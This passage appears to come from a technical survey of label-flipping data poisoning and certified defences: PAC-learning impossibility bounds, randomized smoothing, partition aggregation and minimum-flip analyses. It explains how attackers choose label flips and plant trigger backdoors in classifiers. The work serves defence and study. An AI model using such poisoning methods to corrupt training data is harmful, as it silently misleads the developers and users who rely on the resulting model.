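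The evidence suggests that false labels mainly distort the features of the relabelled examples. In the dog attack, the neighbour test did little better than guessing on the attacked network's features, although activation clustering could still separate many of the relabelled dogs from real cats. Maini and colleagues retrained individual layers on correctly labelled examples, but the network usually still gave the mislabelled images their false labels. However, Umar and colleagues found that the features of new images stay useful under moderate random label noise, so a new output layer may restore much of the accuracy lost to random mistakes.

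A backdoor is harder to repair if training has taught the earlier layers to give triggered trucks the features of deer, because a new output layer that recognises real deer would then classify those trucks as deer too. Dey and Islam tested only deletion followed by full retraining, so their results do not show how often this happens with FLIP.

If the trusted set is small, the developer needs a strong penalty on large weights, because a layer with 512 inputs can usually fit any labels on up to 513 examples. The developer should also keep some trusted examples out of training and use them to test each class separately. If the new layer still confuses two classes far more than the others, the features may be damaged, in which case the whole network needs retraining on cleaned labels. This test will not reveal a backdoor, because the trusted examples do not contain the trigger.

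## What can be proved about false labels

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, so a new attack could defeat them. A proof can cover every attack within a stated limit. Impossibility results show how much error an attacker can force on any training algorithm. In the worst case, an attacker who chooses which 5% of the labels to flip can force an error of 5%, or 10% if the classifier always gives the same answer for the same input.

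Developers can use certificates to prove that a given prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a stated number of training labels. A classifier using a 2020 method made correct predictions for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, each certified against 175 changed labels (0.35% of the training labels).

### Random mistakes

Most of the impossibility results use a model of learning that Valiant introduced in 1984. In this model, an unknown rule from a known class labels every input correctly. The learner has to use randomly drawn examples to find a rule whose error, the share of inputs it labels wrongly, is below ε. A random sample can be misleading, so the learner only has to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

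Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, gave each label an independent chance ρ of being wrong, with ρ below one half. They proved that the learner can still get as close to zero error as it likes, given enough examples, by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule with true error d disagrees with a correct label when the rule is wrong, and with a false label when the rule is right. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

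d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ)

With 20% of the labels false, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that is wrong about 10% of inputs disagrees with 26%. The learner needs enough examples to detect this gap. If there are N possible rules, a standard inequality for random samples shows that this many are enough:

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

For a million rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 9,700 examples are enough at 20% noise and 88,000 at 40%. Without noise, about 170 are enough, because the learner can discard any rule that disagrees with a single example. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general, although they give a fast method for one family of logical formulas.

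### Errors that an attacker chooses

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replaced the random mistakes with an attacker. Each example has an independent chance ρ of coming from him, and he can supply any input with any label. They proved that for almost any class of rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless

ρ < ε/(1 + ε)

For an error of 10%, the attacker's share has to be below about 9.1%.

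The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose one rule classifies messages of type u as spam and messages of type w as legitimate, and another rule does the reverse.

- Under the first rule, type u makes up a share ε of the genuine spam, and the attacker adds messages of type w labelled "spam".
- Under the second rule, type w makes up a share ε of the genuine spam, and the attacker adds messages of type u labelled "spam".

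Among the examples labelled "spam", the attacker's messages make up a share ρ, and the genuine messages of the rarer type make up (1 − ρ)ε. These shares are equal when ρ = ε/(1 + ε), so the training examples have the same mixture under both rules. The attacker does the equivalent with legitimate mail. Any filter the learner produces therefore misclassifies at least a share ε of either the spam or the legitimate mail under one of the two rules.

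This limit assumes an attacker who also chooses the inputs, so it does not carry over directly to label flipping. An attacker who can only flip labels, and only on a random share ρ of the examples, is much weaker. An example is a dishonest annotator who receives a random part of a dataset. Such an attacker can falsify about a share ρ of the labels on any kind of input, so an ideal learner still finds the true label as long as ρ is below one half.

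Xiao and colleagues (2015) give ρ/(1 − ρ) as the lowest possible error under random label noise. This formula rearranges Kearns and Li's limit, which applies to malicious errors. Under random label noise, the error can approach zero. The exception is a learner that sees examples of only one class and knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. For such a learner, Kearns and Li prove the same limit even when the false labels are random.

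### An attacker who picks which labels to flip

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) studies a stronger attacker, who sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt. In one version, called nasty classification noise, the attacker can change only the labels, which is label flipping with a budget of about a fraction ρ of the training labels. The lowest error any algorithm can guarantee is 2ρ, if the classifier it produces always gives the same answer for the same input.

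Suppose a single newsletter makes up 10% of all mail, and the learner can only tell whether it is spam from the training labels. The attacker flips half of the newsletter's labels, which is 5% of the training set. The labels are then evenly split whichever class is correct, so the learner cannot infer the true class from them. A filter that always gives the newsletter the same class will be wrong about 10% of all mail if the newsletter belongs to the other class.

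A filter that picks a class at random for each copy misclassifies about 5% of all mail in both cases. Any answer for a copy that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so a filter's errors on the copies always add up to 10% of all mail across the two cases, and no filter can get below 5% in both.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that classifiers using randomness this way can get arbitrarily close to an error of ρ for any class of rules learnable without noise. The table compares the lowest errors an algorithm can guarantee, with values for ρ = 5% in brackets.

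| Noise model | What can be false | Same answer every time | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Labels of random examples | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Malicious errors | Inputs and labels of random examples | ρ/(1 − ρ) (5.3%) | ½ρ/(1 − ρ) (2.6%) |
| Nasty noise | Inputs and labels of chosen examples | 2ρ (10%) | 1.5ρ (7.5%) |
| Nasty classification noise | Labels of chosen examples | 2ρ (10%) | ρ (5%) |

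The values for malicious and nasty noise are related. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), Blanc showed how to convert an algorithm with error τ under malicious noise into one with error about τ(1 − ρ) + ρ under nasty noise. Substituting ½ρ/(1 − ρ) for τ gives 1.5ρ under nasty noise, and Blanc proved that no conversion can do better in general.

Blanc also showed that a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs lowers the limit for nasty noise from 1.5ρ to ρ. This helps explain the last row of the table, because someone who flips labels leaves the inputs unchanged, so the developer already has such a sample.

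The limit of 2ρ depends on inputs that occur very often, like the newsletter. Blanc shows that if no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data, a developer can make each random choice once, keep the answer, and still have an error close to ρ. An ordinary spam filter sees many near-identical messages, so the 2ρ limit may matter there.

A test set with the same false labels would not reveal the newsletter attack. Half of the newsletter's test labels would be wrong, so the filter's measured error on the newsletter would be 5% of all mail whether its true error was zero or 10%.

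These are limits for the worst possible data, and flipping 5% of the labels in a real dataset may do much less harm. Blanc's algorithm is also not yet practical, because it requires repeatedly finding the rule that best fits a set of labels, which can be intractable.

### Smoothing over the labels

No one can certify the newsletter's class when its labels are evenly split, but most inputs have clearer evidence. Suppose a filter classifies a message by a majority vote of the labels on 100 identical copies, of which 80 are "spam" and 20 are "legitimate". An attacker must flip 30 labels to reach a tie, so the prediction is certified to stay the same under any 29 flips.

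A trained classifier does not usually work by counting votes, but Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to turn any training algorithm into a vote:

1. Flip each training label at random with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the result and record its prediction for the test input.
3. Predict the class that wins the most votes over all possible sets of random flips.

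The random flips partly hide the attacker's. With q = 0.4, a label has a 40% chance of differing from its original value if the attacker left it alone, and a 60% chance if he flipped it. Changing a few labels in this way can only move a limited number of votes. For two classes, if the winning class has a share p of the votes, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of flips r satisfies

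r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

With p = 0.99, this certifies 19 flips at q = 0.4 and none at q = 0.1. More noise increases the number of flips that can be certified for a given p, but it also makes the classifiers less accurate and their votes less one-sided, so the developer has to choose q by trying several values.

Training a classifier for every possible set of flips is out of the question. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid it by keeping the features fixed and training only a linear output layer, using labels of 0 and 1 and the squared error. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training examples, y the list of their labels, and λ the penalty on large weights. The score for a test input with feature vector h is then

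a · y, where a = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h

The classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least ½. The numbers in a depend only on the features, so the developer calculates them once and can then see the effect of any set of labels without retraining. Each random flip affects the sum independently of the others. The Chernoff bound therefore limits the probability that the score falls on the other side of ½, which gives a lower bound on p.

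Estimating p from a sample of random flips would not be precise enough. At q = 0.0001, the formula certifies 23 flips only if the losing class has less than about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ of the votes, which no feasible sample could establish. The Chernoff bound limits that share tightly enough, and the resulting certificate holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

### What the smoothed classifiers achieved

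Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies for at least a given number of label flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured it on several datasets, including Dogfish, which has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. They took the features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without any dogs or fish. At 23 flips, or 1.3% of the labels, certified accuracy was 81.3%. It stayed above 50% until more than 5% of the labels could be false.

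They also attacked an ordinary network in which only the output layer learned from the flipped labels. Flipping 23 labels was enough to change the prediction for more than 99% of the test images. The attacker could choose different flips for each image, which isn't possible with a single poisoned training set, but the certificates also allow for different flips for each image.

On CIFAR-10, the features came from SimCLR, a method that trains without labels. Certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above the 10% expected from guessing until 427. The certificates don't depend on the attacker's goal, so they also cover a backdoor planted through labels alone, provided the developer calculates the certificate for the image containing the trigger. However, FLIP needed between 500 and 1,500 flips on the same dataset to work reliably, and the certificates cover few images at those numbers.

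The method also lowers ordinary accuracy. The smoothed classifier told handwritten 1s from 7s correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The extra computation is small and grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed no difference in running time for most of the datasets. CIFAR-10 took longer because the method compares its ten classes in pairs, but those comparisons can run in parallel.

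### Voting by separate models

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021) limits the effect of each label more directly. The developer divides the training examples into many groups, trains a separate model on the labels in each group, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each label affects only one model, so one flipped label can change at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 300 for spam over legitimate mail, with the other 80 votes going to newsletters. A label flip does the most damage if it moves a vote from spam to legitimate, which narrows the lead by 2. After 159 such flips the vote is 461 to 459, so the prediction is still spam. The 160th flip could produce a tie, which would change the prediction if ties go against spam.

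The developer must divide the examples without using their labels. Otherwise, flipping one label could move an example from one group to another and change two models at once.

However, each model has few labels to learn from. With 1,000 models, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images provide 50 labels each, or about five per class. The models can still learn features from all the images, because the attacker has changed only labels. Using fewer models gives each one more labels but lowers the highest possible certificate, which requires a unanimous vote, from 499 flips with 1,000 models to 49 with 100.

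The certificate also assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a model's vote, which is probably too pessimistic. If the developer could prove that every model needed at least three flips, the 620 to 300 vote would withstand 479 flips instead of 159.

### Exact certificates

Smoothing and partition voting both replace the original classifier with one that is easier to analyse. Their certificates may be lower than the true number of label flips the new classifier can withstand, whereas an exact certificate gives the true number.

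For the linear output layer in Rosenfeld and colleagues' method, the number of label flips a prediction can withstand is easy to calculate if the developer leaves out the random flips. The score is a · y, so flipping label i changes it by the size of a_i, whatever happens to the other labels. Suppose the score is 0.9 and the four flips that lower it most reduce it by 0.15, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.08. The first three lower the score to 0.54, which is still above ½, and the fourth lowers it to 0.46. The prediction therefore has an exact certificate for three flips. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses this method of sorting flips by how much they lower the score.

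Proofs are harder for full networks because the labels also change the features. Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) calculated certificates for very wide networks, which behave during training almost like a classifier with a fixed kernel. The certificates are exact for the idealised fixed-kernel version, but a network of ordinary width can behave differently.

### The fewest flips for one input

A developer may also want to know how vulnerable a prediction is without assuming a particular training algorithm. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows only that the classifier is linear in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (November 2025). They looked for the smallest number of label flips that would let some linear classifier fit every training label and also give a chosen test input the class the attacker wants. In one case with handwritten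 0s and 4s, two flips were enough for a test image of a 0.

They prove that this problem is also NP-hard. The proof starts from vertex cover, a well-known hard problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has at least one chosen end. They turn a network into training data as follows:

- Each input has one coordinate for every point and one extra coordinate.
- Each point becomes a negative example with a 1 in its own coordinate.
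- Each link becomes a positive example with a 1 in the coordinates of its two ends and in the extra coordinate.
- The test input has a 1 only in the extra coordinate, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

The test input is classified as negative only if the weight on the extra coordinate is negative. A link then stays positive only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight, which requires the attacker to flip that point's label. Flipping the link's label instead never reduces the total number of flips. The minimum number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover.

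This argument works only if the classifier has no bias, but the problem as stated allows one. For example, take a network of three points that are all linked. Weights of 5 for each point and 9 for the extra coordinate, with a bias of −10, fit all the original labels and make the test input negative without flipping any labels. Adding many all-zero inputs labelled positive easily repairs the proof by stopping the bias from being negative, so the result still holds.

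Because an exact answer takes too long on large datasets, Gupta and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they divide the training set into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. This sum is never too high, because a classifier for the whole set makes at least as many errors on each part as the best classifier for that part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label to the training set, train a linear classifier, and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong.

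The table gives averages over the test inputs for six of their 15 datasets. The last column shows how often the prediction actually changed when they flipped the labels found for the upper end and trained a new classifier.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower end | Upper end | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-drawn digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
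| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Emo, BERT text features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The ranges are wide. The average lower end was zero in five of the 15 datasets. For census income, the lower end was zero for most test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them. A linear classifier can usually fit any labels on a part with no more examples than features, so such a part adds nothing to the sum. This probably explains many of the low values, although the Emo data, with 768 features, had the highest average.

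The upper end can also overstate how many labels an attacker has to flip. It counts every training example the new classifier gets wrong, including those an honestly trained classifier would also get wrong. If no linear rule can predict loan defaults well, much of the 3,548 is ordinary error. An earlier method that uses knowledge of the classifier and its loss needed far fewer flips on some data. For film reviews represented by word counts, it needed an average of 67 flips, compared with 1,758.

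The upper end does not guarantee success either, as the digits show. Flipping those labels makes a suitable classifier possible, but the developer's training algorithm may produce a different one. For the same reason, the lower end is not a certificate for a particular developer's classifier. It assumes a classifier that fits all the false labels, but ordinary training often leaves some unfitted and may change the prediction after fewer flips.

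Gupta and colleagues suggest that people could use the method to challenge a decision. If a model rejected someone's loan application, that person could ask which few labels would have changed the outcome if they had been different, then check whether any of them were wrong.

### Why certificates are low, and what they omit

The number of label flips needed to change a prediction is higher than the number certified as safe and no higher than the number used in a successful attack. Part of the gap between these two numbers comes from the formula for label smoothing, which has to hold for every training algorithm that produces the same share of votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derive a tighter version that certifies about twice as many flips but takes much more computation to set up. When they attacked their own smoothed classifiers, the results were reasonably close to the certificates,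 so better mathematics alone may not raise the certified numbers much.

A certificate shows that a prediction is the one the developer would have got from the original labels, provided the attacker flipped no more than the certified number. The developer usually does not know how many labels the attacker flipped. Even when the certificate holds, the prediction may be wrong. A high certificate is therefore not enough to make a classifier useful. For example, a classifier that calls every message legitimate withstands any number of flips.

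Certificates for a linear output layer also assume that the features do not depend on the suspect labels. If a developer trains the whole network on those labels, a flip can also change X, h and every number in a, and the certificate does not cover the flips that shaped the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that learning features from poisoned labels could lower performance, and they use features learned from other data or without labels. With partition voting, each model can learn its own features from labels, because those labels affect only that model's vote.

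Even with fixed features, the penalty λ can still depend slightly on the labels. The proof treats λ as fixed, but in their experiments Rosenfeld and colleagues set it using an estimate of the noise in the training labels. An attacker who flips labels could shift that estimate slightly, so for a strict guarantee the developer should choose λ without using the suspect labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe their method as a certified defence against clean-label attacks, arguing that altering an image so it no longer matches its label is equivalent to changing the label. The proof does not support this, because altering a training image changes its row of X and therefore the weight of every other label. A label certificate also does not protect against someone who edits the output layer after training.
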